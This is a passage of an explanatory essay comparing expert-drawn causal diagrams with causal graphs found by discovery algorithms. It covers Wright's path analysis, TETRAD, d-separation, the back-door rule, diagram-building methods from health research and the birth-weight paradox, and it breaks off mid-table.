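# Causal Models Drawn by People and Causal Graphs Found by Algorithms: What Each Is Good For and Where Each Fails

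## Causal diagrams and the two ways of using them

A causal model describes which things in a system cause which others. Epidemiologists, economists, geneticists and sociologists use such models to work out what would happen if somebody changed something, such as putting patients on a drug or paying for more teachers. The model is usually drawn as a causal diagram, in which each variable is named and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A person who knows the subject can draw the diagram to set down what they believe and work out what follows. Alternatively, a person can use an algorithm to try to infer the diagram from a dataset, which researchers call causal discovery.

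Either way, the diagram is meant to predict what happens when someone changes a variable, which ordinary statistics does not do. The philosopher Richard Scheines gives an example in his survey *Computation and Causation*. A doctor who notices that a stranger has tar-stained fingers should raise their estimate of the stranger's risk of lung cancer, because people with stained fingers mostly smoke. But if a health ministry hands out tar-solvent soap and everyone uses it, nobody's risk changes. The doctor predicts after *seeing* a value and the ministry after *setting* it, so the same data on fingers and cancer can be very useful to the doctor but no use to the ministry.

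Scheines defines causation in terms of setting variables to values. X is a cause of Y, against a given background, if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to the other. X is a *direct* cause if this is still true when all the other variables in the model are also set to some fixed values. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the model includes, and adding one between X and Y may replace one arrow with two. Scheines admits that the definition is circular, since setting something is already causing it. He keeps it because it captures the asymmetry of causation (smoking stains fingers, but staining people's fingers does not make them smoke) and because, in his view, two thousand years of attempts to define causation in other terms have failed.

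### Diagrams, equations and interventions

In the strict sense, a causal diagram is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Its arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly causes, and following them never leads from a variable back to itself. The diagram contains no numbers. A structural causal model adds them through a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term representing everything the model leaves out.

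The equations need the arrows because algebra alone doesn't determine which variable is the cause. The equation Y = aX + noise can be rearranged to give X in terms of Y, and the diagram specifies which version is causal. The noise in each equation must also be independent of the causes in that equation. The rearranged equation fails this condition because Y contains the noise.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the equations, it replaces the variable's own equation with a constant and leaves the rest alone. In the diagram, it erases every arrow into the variable and keeps the arrows that leave it. Washing off the stains with soap erases the arrow from smoking to stained fingers, and with it the only connection between stains and cancer. Many authors write this operation as do(X = x), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

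This idealisation can fail in two ways. First, a law against smoking counts as an intervention on smoking only if it works and directly affects nothing else in the model. Scheines, Spirtes and colleagues point out in *The TETRAD Project* that we cannot determine from any model whether a law meets these conditions. Second, the variable itself may combine components with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who recommend lowering total cholesterol without knowing that it combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented numbers, a person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.1 probability of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, but 0.8 if HDL is low and LDL is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect, and a randomised trial of one particular diet would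 give a clear-looking answer without revealing that other diets could have different effects.

### An example with known numbers

Take an imaginary school and four measurements on each student: Skill before the course starts, the amount of Tutoring the student takes, the Exam mark, and the strength of the Recommendation a teacher writes at the end. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation. The school works like this:

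```
Skill          = noise                                (variance 1)
Tutoring       = 0.6 Skill + noise                    (variance 0.64)
Exam           = 0.3 Tutoring + 0.5 Skill + noise     (variance 0.48)
Recommendation = 0.5 Tutoring + 0.5 Exam + noise      (variance 0.20)
```

The four noise terms are independent of one another. The diagram has five arrows: Skill points to Tutoring and Exam, Tutoring points to Exam and Recommendation, and Exam points to Recommendation. The positive 0.6 means that stronger students sign up for more tutoring here. There is no arrow from Skill to Recommendation because the teacher judges the student's ability only by the tutoring record and the exam. Leaving out that arrow makes a claim about the school, just as including each of the others does.

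Suppose we observe a student whose Tutoring is one unit above average. Such students have an average Skill of 0.6, so their expected Exam mark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60. Now suppose the school picks students at random and sets their Tutoring to 1. This removes the equation for Tutoring, and Skill averages 0 in this group as in any random group, so the expected mark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30. Half of the apparent benefit of tutoring came from the higher Skill of the students who take it. Recommendation and Exam have a correlation of 0.80, but forging a glowing letter does not change the mark, so the gap between observing and intervening is even wider for them.

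### Which paths carry association

A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether it carries association depends on the variables in the middle, and the arrows at each of these can be arranged in only three ways.

In a chain, such as Tutoring → Exam → Recommendation, the arrows run one way through the middle variable. The middle variable is a mediator because part of the effect of Tutoring on Recommendation passes through it. In a fork, such as Tutoring ← Skill → Exam, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Skill confounds the effect of Tutoring on Exam, which accounts for the extra 0.30 above. In both structures, the outer two variables are associated until one holds the middle variable fixed, which in the chain means comparing only students with the same Exam mark.

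A collider behaves the opposite way. It is a common effect, with both arrows pointing into it, like Recommendation in Tutoring → Recommendation ← Exam. A collider transmits no association when left alone, but holding it fixed can create one between its causes. For example, a bell might ring whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses when the bell rang, a tail on one coin guarantees a head on the other. Holding fixed something further downstream, such as a neighbour's complaint about the bell, has a similar but weaker effect.

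A path is open if every collider on it is held fixed (or has a descendant held fixed) and no other variable on it is. Otherwise it is blocked. If every path between two variables is blocked, the two are conditionally independent given the variables held fixed, meaning that once those are known, learning the value of one gives no further information about the other. This criterion is called d-separation. Inferring blocked paths from independence is less safe, because the associations along two open paths can cancel exactly.

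In the school example, Skill and Recommendation are the only pair that becomes independent when other variables are held fixed. They are correlated, but among students with the same Tutoring and the same Exam mark, Skill gives no further help in predicting Recommendation.

In a linear model with standardised variables, each path between two variables that is open when nothing is held fixed contributes the product of the coefficients along it. The correlation between the two variables is the sum of these products.

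| Pair | Open paths | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, Tutoring | direct 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Skill, Exam | direct 0.5; through Tutoring 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Tutoring, Exam | direct 0.3; back through Skill 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tutoring, Recommendation | direct 0.5; through Exam 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15; back through Skill, then Exam 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Exam, Recommendation | direct 0.5; back through Tutoring 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15; back through Skill, then Tutoring 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.80 |
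| Skill, Recommendation | through Tutoring 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30; through Exam 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25; through Tutoring, then Exam 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.64 |

Someone with a large dataset from this school, but without the equations, could learn only what is in the right-hand column about how the variables are related.

### Guinea pigs and the quarrel with Niles

The rule behind the table is a century old and comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright. He allowed a path to go back along the arrows and then forward, but "never forward and then back", which is the ban on colliders. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs how Wright first used the rule. Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each determine the coat pattern of guinea pigs. He could not find out by experiment, and a correlation combines the contributions of all the connecting paths. So in 1920 he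 drew a diagram of two littermates, their parents and the germ cells between them, with a coefficient on each arrow: h from an animal's genes to its coat, e from the environment the litter shares, d from accidents of development, and a and b along the hereditary steps.

Then he wrote equations. The causes of one animal's coat account for all its variation, so h² + e² + d² = 1. Littermates resemble each other through both parents and through their shared environment, so their correlation equals 2h²a²b² + e². The values of a and b came from Mendel's laws, and the correlations came from measurements. For animals that mated at random, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to developmental accident, which left almost nothing for the shared environment. He could not have done this without the genetics, because the data only gave the sizes of arrows he already had reason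 to draw.

Wright set out the general method in 1921 and named two uses for it. It can measure the strength of known causal relations, and it can give the logical consequences of any hypothesis about unknown ones. Within a year the method was attacked by Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University, who followed the statistician Karl Pearson in regarding causation as a muddled name for perfect correlation. Niles thought it a fallacy that anyone could set up in advance "a comparatively simple graphic system" that truly showed how variables act on each other. He argued that each cause has causes of its own, and that anyone who followed them back would end up drawing the whole universe. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) reprints much of the exchange.

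Wright's reply of 1923 bears on everything people have since asked of causal diagrams. He had "never made the preposterous claim" that his theory offered "a general formula for the deduction of causal relations". Combining correlations with causal knowledge was one thing, he wrote, and deducing causes from correlations another, and he had proposed only the combination. Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound enough if one granted the assumptions, "but I do not grant them". (His first paper had in fact offered supposed mathematical counterexamples. Dong notes that Niles drew them without arrowheads.)

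Wright answered Niles's objection about the universe only by saying that in practice one can isolate a part of it well enough. The objection was stronger than Wright allowed. Dong explains that the proper justification came decades later. A diagram can leave out remote causes provided that the outside influences on it are statistically independent of one another. In the school example, this means assuming that the four noise terms are independent. If ambitious parents both pay for tutoring and help with revision, the noise in Tutoring and the noise in Exam share a source, and the diagram is wrong unless it includes the parents.

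Few people took up path analysis at first. The psychologist Barbara Burks used it in 1928 to study the intelligence of foster children and warned that it "cannot, itself, uncover what is cause and what is effect". Sociologists rediscovered it in the 1960s. Denis and Legerski conclude from this history that path analysis has no special claim to be causal and that users should drop the causal language. That seems too strong, because their own quotations show that Wright was open about where the causal content came from, and without that content his guinea-pig coefficients would have been of no use.

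### TETRAD and Pearl

Causal discovery starts from Wright's other use of diagrams, deriving the consequences of an uncertain hypothesis. If each candidate diagram has consequences for the correlations, researchers can check the candidates against the data and reject some. In 1982 the philosopher Clark Glymour and his graduate student Scheines were trying to do this with a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman had used early in the twentieth century to argue for a single general intelligence.

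Suppose one hidden factor is the only thing connecting four measurements W, X, Y and Z, with coefficients a, b, c and d. The correlation of W and X is then ab, that of Y and Z is cd, and their product is abcd. The other two ways of pairing the measurements also give abcd. Only some causal structures guarantee this equality, which is called a "vanishing tetrad difference". In the school, the three pairings give 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.544 and 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384, so a single hidden factor ("good students are good at everything") cannot account for all four measurements. Reaching this conclusion takes no knowledge of schools, as long as the relations are linear and the sample is large.

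Working out by hand which diagrams implied which equalities was tedious and error-prone. Scheines recalls that he and Glymour would redo one example several times and get a different answer each time, until Glymour suggested that he write a program and Scheines bought a book on Pascal. By 1984 the two of them and Kevin Kelly had an automatic procedure for correcting a given model, and in 1987 the three published a book on the method with Peter Spirtes. The program was called TETRAD.

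Scheines's group lacked a general link between diagrams and data that did not depend on linear equations. It came from computer scientists in the 1980s who wanted machines to reason under uncertainty. A full table of probabilities doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable added, so Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, used directed graphs to store only the dependences that matter. Exposure → Infection → Symptoms then takes five numbers instead of seven, and the saving is enormous for long chains. Pearl and his students also devised d-separation, a rule for reading independences off the graph. At first the arrows did not have to mean causes. When Scheines's group came across this work around 1988, they realised that their linear causal models were a special case of Pearl's networks and that d-separation was the link they needed. Both groups went on to treat the arrows as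 causal and to model an intervention by erasing the arrows into the variable it sets, an idea with forerunners among economists as early as 1943.

Pearl's causal diagrams can be used in two ways. A person can draw one and read off what it implies, or a program can start from the independences in a dataset and look for the diagrams that would produce them.

### Where the arrows should come from

In *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019) make a clear case for having people draw the arrows in causal diagrams. They sort data analysis into three tasks, which they illustrate with strokes in women. Description summarises data, for example by sorting women aged 60 to 80 who have had a stroke into groups. Prediction maps inputs to outputs, such as a woman's characteristics to her probability of having a stroke next year. Counterfactual prediction, which includes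 causal inference, estimates what would happen if the world were different, such as whether starting a statin would lower her risk.

Prediction needs an expert to choose the question and the data. An algorithm can then take over, because it can check its predictions against what happened. Causal inference also needs an expert during the analysis, to describe the causal structure, and no score computed from the data can show whether that description is right. In a class, for example, students can compete to build the best predictive model, and their models can be ranked by accuracy. Causal estimates can't be ranked this way, because teams with different knowledge of the subject get different answers and often nothing in the dataset shows which is closer to the truth.

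Their main example is smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so a procedure that picks variables by association will adjust for it and so compare babies of similar weight. Among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often. This is because a light baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be light for a worse reason, such as a birth defect, and not because smoking protects babies. Birthweight is a collider, an effect of both smoking and these other causes, so an expert would not adjust for it. Hernán and colleagues add that an expert can also name a confounder that nobody measured, whereas an algorithm that ignores causal structure gives no warning of one.

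The school example partly supports them. The correlation between Skill and Tutoring is 0.60 whichever way the arrow points. If tutoring built Skill instead of attracting skilled students, setting Tutoring one unit higher would raise the Exam mark by 0.60 rather than 0.30, but all six correlations would stay the same. To choose the arrow's direction, somebody has to know that the school measured Skill before the tutoring began.

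In their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines take the opposite view. Social scientists, epidemiologists and engineers constantly draw causal conclusions from data without experiments, and they find it "very odd indeed" that statisticians make a living from this work while calling it unwarranted. They hold that the usual arguments against inferring causes without experiments are unsound. Given a few general assumptions linking causes to probabilities, they prove which features of a diagram can be determined from the data and which cannot, and they describe procedures for finding the features that can. They estimated that these procedures could handle a hundred variables or more if each had few direct connections and the sample was large. Carnegie Mellon University's *About Tetrad* now gives a figure of a million in some cases.

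The best argument for finding causal graphs by algorithm is that a third variable can reveal something about causal direction. A correlation between two variables doesn't show which is the cause, and according to Scheines, most twentieth-century statisticians concluded that larger systems must be hopeless too. He thinks the opposite is true. Suppose X and Z are independent and Y is associated with both. Then, barring exact cancellation, Y causes neither, because if Y caused X, whatever connects Y to Z would also connect X to Z.

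The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both think statistics went wrong when its founders reserved causal conclusions for randomised experiments. Hernán and colleagues suggest that diagrams could help combine learning algorithms with expert knowledge by representing the several structures that this knowledge leaves open. Scheines and colleagues say they do not want to replace well-founded theory, and they want search procedures to use whatever knowledge there is. Their results are "mathematical, not moral" in that they show what follows from an assumption and leave the investigator to decide whether to make it.

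They disagree about how much trustworthy knowledge an investigator usually has. Hernán and colleagues consider this knowledge fallible and often impossible to verify, but think there is enough of it in medicine to answer a narrow question, such as the average effect of one treatment. Scheines and colleagues find that theory in social science is rarely, if ever, strong enough to single out one model. Several plausible diagrams remain, some with opposite implications for policy, and a researcher who draws only one hides the others. A search over the data at least shows the alternatives. The procedures that Spirtes and Scheines describe return "can't tell" for a causal relation that the data leave undecided.

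## Drawing a diagram from what people know

People who know a subject well rarely have a causal diagram of it in their heads. They know many separate facts, and someone has to ask them questions to turn those facts into arrows. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, searched for published guides to doing this and found eleven. The guides' combined advice is roughly the following steps, applied here to the school.

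1. State the question as an intervention. Name the variable that somebody would set, the values to compare, the outcome, the people and the dates. "Does tutoring work?" becomes "How much would the average Exam mark in June change if the school set every student's Tutoring this term one unit above the present average?"
2. Write down the outcome and whatever affects it. For the Exam mark, this might be Tutoring, Skill, sleep and help at home.
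3. Add every common cause, first of Tutoring and Exam and then of each pair of variables now on the page. Ambitious parents who influence both Tutoring and Exam belong in the diagram even if the school has no data on them.
4. Draw the arrows. Placing earlier variables on the left helps, because every arrow should then run from left to right.
5. Defend each missing arrow. An arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, while leaving it out claims that the effect is exactly zero. Four variables make six pairs, so the school diagram with its five arrows makes one such claim, about Skill and Recommendation.
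6. Record the reasons. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, described every arrow in writing and sent the text back to their medical experts for correction. Most researchers publish much less, and *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reports no stated justification for the arrows in 50 of 72 diagrams.

The guides differ on how to choose the arrows. Six start with none and add those that theory or logic suggests, while two start with an arrow between every pair of variables and remove the implausible ones. Removing arrows seems better to me, because a pair that everybody forgot to discuss keeps its arrow, and an unnecessary arrow is usually a safer mistake than a missing one.

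### Variables that nobody can set

The question in step 1 needs a variable with a definite effect. Total cholesterol doesn't have one because it combines LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines called their cholesterol example hypothetical, but *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) presents it as a real event. According to that paper, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and some found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease while others found the opposite.

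Some choices of variables leave no valid way to draw the arrows. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example with only total cholesterol and heart disease in the model. The two are correlated, but the model is invalid whichever way the arrow points. Replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL solves the problem.

But a mixed variable is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that medium total cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is the high one. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that only HDL causes. Whether a variable is too vague therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

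De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025), in *Building causal models in pain research*, show that defining terms can take a lot of work. They began by asking how cognitive factors affect chronic pain and ended up comparing people who score below the population norm on the Trail Making Test, a timed test of attention and task switching, with people who score at or above it. The outcome was whether pain that severely restricts someone's life still does so at least six months later. Writing out definitions also exposed overlaps, such as the one between "pain anxiety" and "pain-related fear". Even with these definitions, a low score could come from an injury, poor sleep or medication, which may not have the same effect on pain, so specifying the test score doesn't fully settle what an intervention would change.

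### Asking a room of experts

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, wanted to know how online consultation, in which patients and clinicians exchange written messages, affects English health services. They invited twenty people to a 2.5-hour online workshop: patients, clinicians, researchers, health service commissioners and two industry representatives. In three groups, the participants spent half an hour brainstorming outcomes and reasons patients use online consultation. Each group then spent another half-hour refining a diagram for one outcome, such as the use of hospital services.

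The research team planned to start refining the diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables and ask which ones to remove. Instead, participants spent most of the discussion finding confounders, and the team had to fill in the remaining arrows afterwards. Participants new to diagrams could not draw their own, so the facilitators drew for them. The team had also made a second diagram from published studies, but there was no time to discuss it, and few participants replied when the team emailed it to them.

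For hospital use, the two diagrams shared seven confounders. The literature added six that the experts had not mentioned, including the patient's gender and the clinician's experience. The experts added English language level and digital literacy, which the team had not found in the literature. These two seem important for a service that patients use by typing messages, so the workshop was probably worth holding even though it produced fewer confounders than the literature. But the same team drew the literature diagram, wrote up the experts' diagram and merged the two, with little checking by anyone else.

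Interviews are easier to arrange than a meeting of everyone. For *Central venous catheter infections*, the researchers interviewed clinicians from Australia, Japan and France for about 45 minutes each, then presented the results and a draft diagram at an online workshop.

### Extracting a diagram from published studies

Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) devised a procedure for building a diagram from a literature review, described in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*. The reviewer first *maps* each study by drawing an arrow from the supposed cause to the outcome, and arrows from every variable the study adjusted for to both of them, so that all the variables end up connected.

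In the next stage, *translation*, the reviewer tests each arrow in both directions, asking whether the cause could have come before the effect, whether the effect is plausible, whether any theory supports it, and whether the outcome would differ if everyone in the study had one value of the cause instead of another. The reviewer deletes or reverses an arrow that fails on timing or plausibility, but doesn't remove one only because it lacks a theory. In the final stage, *integration*, the reviewer combines the remaining arrows in one diagram and merges variables that measure much the same thing.

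Ferguson and colleagues demonstrate this on an imaginary study of whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. The study adjusted for the adolescents' sex and their use of other substances, so mapping draws both as common causes of the parents' and the adolescents' drinking. Translation removes the arrow between sex and the parents' drinking, since neither could affect the other. It also reverses the arrow from the adolescents' substance use to the parents' drinking, because the substance use came later and may be a result of that drinking. The study may therefore have adjusted away part of the effect it set out to measure.

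Campbell (2021), in *Examining the relationship between physical activity and cognitive function*, used the procedure for a doctoral thesis. His search returned 5,898 records, and 60 studies were eligible. He ranked these by how many variables they adjusted for and used the top 21, because the others only repeated variables he already had. The 21 studies supplied 73 variables, which he merged into 56. Campbell and Cullen (2023), in *Estimating the effect of physical activity on cognitive function*, then used a causal model to guide an analysis of 334,227 British adults.

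None of the 21 studies had used a diagram, and they usually picked confounders by statistical significance. The procedure therefore collects whatever earlier researchers thought to measure, and most of the causal content comes from the reviewer's own tests. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that much of the confounding structure rests more on theory than on evidence, and they ask reviewers to publish a log of their decisions so that others can object. Reviewers can also lose arrows when they first extract links from the studies. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* extracted the links that were statistically significant in the original studies. This rule omits an arrow whenever a study was too small to detect the effect, even though omitting an arrow makes the strongest kind of claim, that there is no direct effect.

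Poppe and colleagues add that the procedure quickly becomes unworkable when there are many studies on a topic and has little to draw on when there are few. They recommend a quicker review of similar studies to list the common causes, followed by a discussion with experts.

### Drawing before collecting the data

Poppe and colleagues condensed the eleven guides into six recommendations: draw the diagram as early as possible, define the cause and the outcome, add common causes, consider how people entered the study, consider measurement error, and use the result in the analysis. Their example is a study of whether exercise improves working memory in people aged 65 to 80. If participants report their exercise from memory, their working memory will affect the answers, so reported exercise and working memory could be associated even if exercise had no effect. Researchers who draw this beforehand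 can use activity trackers instead. If active people and people worried about their memory are both more likely to volunteer, participation is a collider, and the study holds it fixed because it has data only on participants.

De Paepe and colleagues combined these steps with the phases of Rodrigues's workshop. After some training, eight researchers worked on one diagram for two half-days. Seven people with chronic pain listed 60 factors in a two-hour meeting, and five earlier studies supplied a third set of factors. The workshop that merged the three sets took place fourteen months after the first training session. The final diagram had 18 confounders, compared with one to eight in the earlier studies. The patients contributed factors such as medication side effects and trauma later in life.

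Having more confounders does not show that the diagram is right. Reviewers of the paper questioned the team's decision to leave out genetic and environmental factors. The team had assumed that these act through variables already included. The method records that assumption, so the reviewers could dispute it.

### When the experts don't know

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, describe their experience with users of DoWhy, a free software library that requires a causal graph before it estimates anything. They found that some domain experts confuse correlation with causation, and that others don't understand the system well enough to draw it. They give no figures for how common these problems are. The confusion matters because the diagram is supposed to add information that the data lack. A teacher who draws an arrow from Skill to Recommendation only because good students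 get good letters has added nothing beyond the correlation of 0.64 already in the data.

Asking about interventions helps, because a question like "If we raised this and changed nothing else, would that change?" is harder to answer from a correlation. Sharma and colleagues suggest software that puts such what-if scenarios to experts. De Paepe and colleagues also warn against mistaking what is true of one person for what holds on average, a particular risk when patients describe their own illness. If nobody knows whether one thing causes another, it is more honest to leave the arrow in and mark it as doubtful.

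### Diagrams too large to defend

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of variables. Rodrigues and colleagues ended with at least 17 variables, and so at least 136 pairs. Their half-hour refinement session would have allowed at most about 13 seconds for each pair. Campbell's 56 variables make 1,540 pairs, too many for anyone to argue for every missing arrow.

One remedy is to draw only part of the graph. Sharma and colleagues point out that this is usually enough for someone studying one cause and one outcome, and algorithms can combine partial graphs drawn by different people. Another remedy is to merge variables, as De Paepe and colleagues did when they grouped age, education, first language and other variables under "Demographic factors".

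Merging variables can bring back the cholesterol problem, though. Ferguson and colleagues allow a reviewer to merge variables that belong to one broader concept, or that have the same arrows going in and out. In a diagram about heart disease alone, LDL and HDL could meet both conditions, because both are kinds of cholesterol and have an arrow to heart disease. The arrows don't show that one effect is harmful and the other protective. De Paepe and colleagues avoid this by merging variables only to make the diagram easier to read and keeping them separate in the analysis.

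### Feedback

If a poor mark makes a student take more tutoring, Tutoring affects Exam and Exam affects Tutoring. This is a loop, which a DAG cannot contain. The solution is to split each variable by date: autumn Tutoring → winter Exam → spring Tutoring → summer Exam. Poppe and colleagues call this "unrolling" the loop.

Splitting the variables by term makes the analysis harder. The winter mark is now a mediator for autumn Tutoring and a confounder for spring Tutoring, so an ordinary regression will misestimate the effect of both terms together whether or not it includes the mark. Epidemiologists developed g-methods for this problem. The school also needs measurements from each term. If everything was recorded only once, one guide advises drawing the arrow in the direction of the stronger effect, but that hides the weaker one, and drawing two diagrams seems better.

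The dates of events can only rule arrows out. *Experience sampling method studies in physical activity research* (2025) stresses that coming before something is not enough to make it a cause. Unrolling a feedback loop into time steps also fits poorly where variables influence each other continuously, as many health behaviours do.

### When experts disagree

Ramsay and colleagues agreed easily on childhood urinary infections, because many of the causes and effects were visible events that happened in a clear order. The pain researchers could not agree whether habits such as smoking and exercise are a confounder or a mediator, so they drew them as a mediator and planned to repeat the analysis with them as a confounder. Rodrigues and colleagues also accept that a workshop may end with several diagrams instead of one.

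Analysts draw each rival diagram, estimate the effect under each and see whether the answer changes. It can change completely. Sharma and colleagues simulate a treatment that affects the outcome only through a third variable. By their equations, the treatment raises the outcome by 9 on average. An analyst who mistakes the third variable for a confounder and adjusts for it gets a precise estimate of zero, and cannot detect the mistake from the data.

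Disputes about the school also vary in how much they matter. If two teachers disagree about the arrow from Skill to Recommendation, the effect of Tutoring on Exam is 0.30 under both diagrams, so they don't need to settle the question to estimate it. Reversing the arrow between Skill and Tutoring, however, doubles the effect. A teacher might also suspect that ambitious parents influence both Tutoring and Exam. If that influence gave the noise in the two variables a correlation of only 0.17, the effect would fall to 0.15, and all six correlations in the data would stay the same.

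Working with rival diagrams works best when experts dispute only a few arrows. Even five disputed pairs of variables, with three options each (an arrow one way, the other way or none), give up to 243 diagrams. When the rival diagrams agree, they can still all omit a common cause that every expert overlooked.

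## Reasoning with the diagram and testing it

The school wants to know what would happen to Exam marks if it set students' Tutoring, but its records show only what happened when students chose their own. An analyst can often estimate the effect from these records by adjustment, which means comparing students who are alike on certain other variables. Which variables to use depends on the diagram.

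### The back-door rule

In the school example, the arrow from Tutoring to Exam represents the effect the school is asking about. The path Tutoring ← Skill → Exam also creates an association between the two. Pearl calls it a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing *into* Tutoring. Setting Tutoring from outside would erase that arrow and close the path. An analyst who has only records must close it some other way.

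The back-door rule says that adjusting for a set of variables gives the effect of a cause on an outcome if:

1. nothing in the set is a descendant of the cause, meaning something that the cause affects directly or through other variables, and
2. holding the set fixed blocks every back-door path from the cause to the outcome.

The economist Guido Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, explains how to get from such a set Z to the effect. For a cause X and an outcome Y:

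```
P(Y | do(X = x)) = sum over z of  P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)
```

The analyst finds the outcome among cases with the same z, then averages over z, weighting each value by how common it is in the whole population. Weighting by everyone's Skill in this way gives 0.30, while weighting by the Skill of the students who chose one extra unit of Tutoring gives the observed 0.60.

Skill satisfies the rule because it isn't a descendant of Tutoring and it blocks the only back-door path. Recommendation doesn't, because Tutoring affects it.

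### Four answers from the same data

An analyst who regresses Exam on Tutoring and one other variable Z looks for the coefficients b and c that make b × Tutoring + c × Z the best linear prediction of Exam. When every variable has variance 1, the best prediction has to satisfy two equations, in which r stands for a correlation:

```
r(Tutoring, Exam) = b + c × r(Tutoring, Z)
r(Z, Exam)        = b × r(Tutoring, Z) + c
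```

Solving them for the coefficient of Tutoring gives

```
b = [r(Tutoring, Exam) − r(Tutoring, Z) × r(Z, Exam)] / [1 − r(Tutoring, Z)²]
```

With no adjustment, b is the correlation, 0.60. With Skill as Z, b = (0.60 − 0.60 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.192 / 0.64 = 0.30, which is the true effect. With Recommendation as Z, b = (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.04 / 0.36 = −0.11. Adjusting for both requires solving three equations and gives −0.19.

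| Adjusted for | Coefficient of Tutoring | Variation in Exam explained |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 | 36% |
| Skill | 0.30 | 52% |
| Recommendation | −0.11 | 64% |
| Skill and Recommendation | −0.19 | 70% |

The negative numbers come from the way the teacher writes letters. A letter reflects tutoring and the exam mark in equal parts, plus some noise. If two students have equally strong letters but one had more tutoring, the other probably had a better exam mark. So among students with equally strong letters, more tutoring goes with lower marks, even though tutoring raises the mark of everyone who gets it.

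Adjusting for Skill alone gives the right estimate, but adding Recommendation "to be safe" gives an estimate further from the truth than adjusting for nothing. The right-hand column shows that the regression with the worst estimate also predicts Exam best, so an analyst who chooses variables by fit would choose the last row.

### Checking a larger diagram

With dozens of arrows it is easy to miss a path by eye. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, set out a mechanical check for clinical researchers, which they take from Pearl:

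1. Make sure that none of the variables chosen for adjustment is a descendant of the cause.
2. Delete every variable that isn't the cause, the outcome, a chosen variable, or an ancestor (a direct or indirect cause) of one of these.
3. Delete all arrows leaving the cause.
4. Draw a line between any two variables that have an arrow into the same third variable.
5. Remove the arrowheads.
6. Delete every line that touches a chosen variable.

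If no route now connects the cause to the outcome, the chosen set is sufficient. For Skill in the school, step 2 removes Recommendation, step 3 removes the arrow from Tutoring to Exam, and step 6 removes everything else. Step 1 is necessary because without it, Skill and Recommendation together would pass, since step 3 deletes the arrow that makes Recommendation a collider.

A set of variables can also fail the check even when adjusting for it would reduce bias. For example, adjusting for a close marker of a confounder usually reduces bias but doesn't block the path completely. Shrier and Platt therefore recommend using the check to approve sets but not to rule them out.

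The rule of adjusting only for earlier variables excludes Recommendation, which the teacher writes after the exam, but an example from Shrier and Platt shows that this rule is not enough. They ask whether warming up before a game prevents injuries. In their diagram, adjusting for muscle fatigue and tissue weakness is sufficient, and a researcher then considers adding previous injury, which happened before the warm-up. Previous injury also passes the usual statistical tests for a confounder, because it is associated with both warming up and new injuries, and adding it changes the estimate.

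But previous injury has two causes in the diagram. A motivated, aggressive team gets injured more and also complies better with the warm-up. A contact sport leads to more past injuries and more injuries in today's game. Holding previous injury fixed creates an association between motivation and contact sport, and through them between warming up and today's injury. Adding previous injury therefore biases an estimate that was unbiased without it.

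### The low-weight babies of smokers

Hernán and colleagues' example of smoking in pregnancy is known as the birth-weight paradox, which puzzled epidemiologists for decades. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces it to Jacob Yerushalmy, who found that smokers' babies died less often than nonsmokers' only below about 3,000 grams, and more often overall. Later studies found the same pattern when they compared twins with single babies, older with younger mothers, and women with and without high blood pressure in pregnancy. It would be strange if all these factors protected small babies.

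Hernán and colleagues' explanation was that birthweight is a collider. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there are 100,000 babies of non-smokers and 100,000 babies of smokers. In each group, 2,000 have a serious birth defect. All of those are light, and 20% of them die. Among the other babies, smoking raises the share who are light from 5% to 15% and doubles the risk of death from 1% to 2%, whatever their weight. Weight itself has no effect on death in this example.

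| | Non-smokers' babies | Smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
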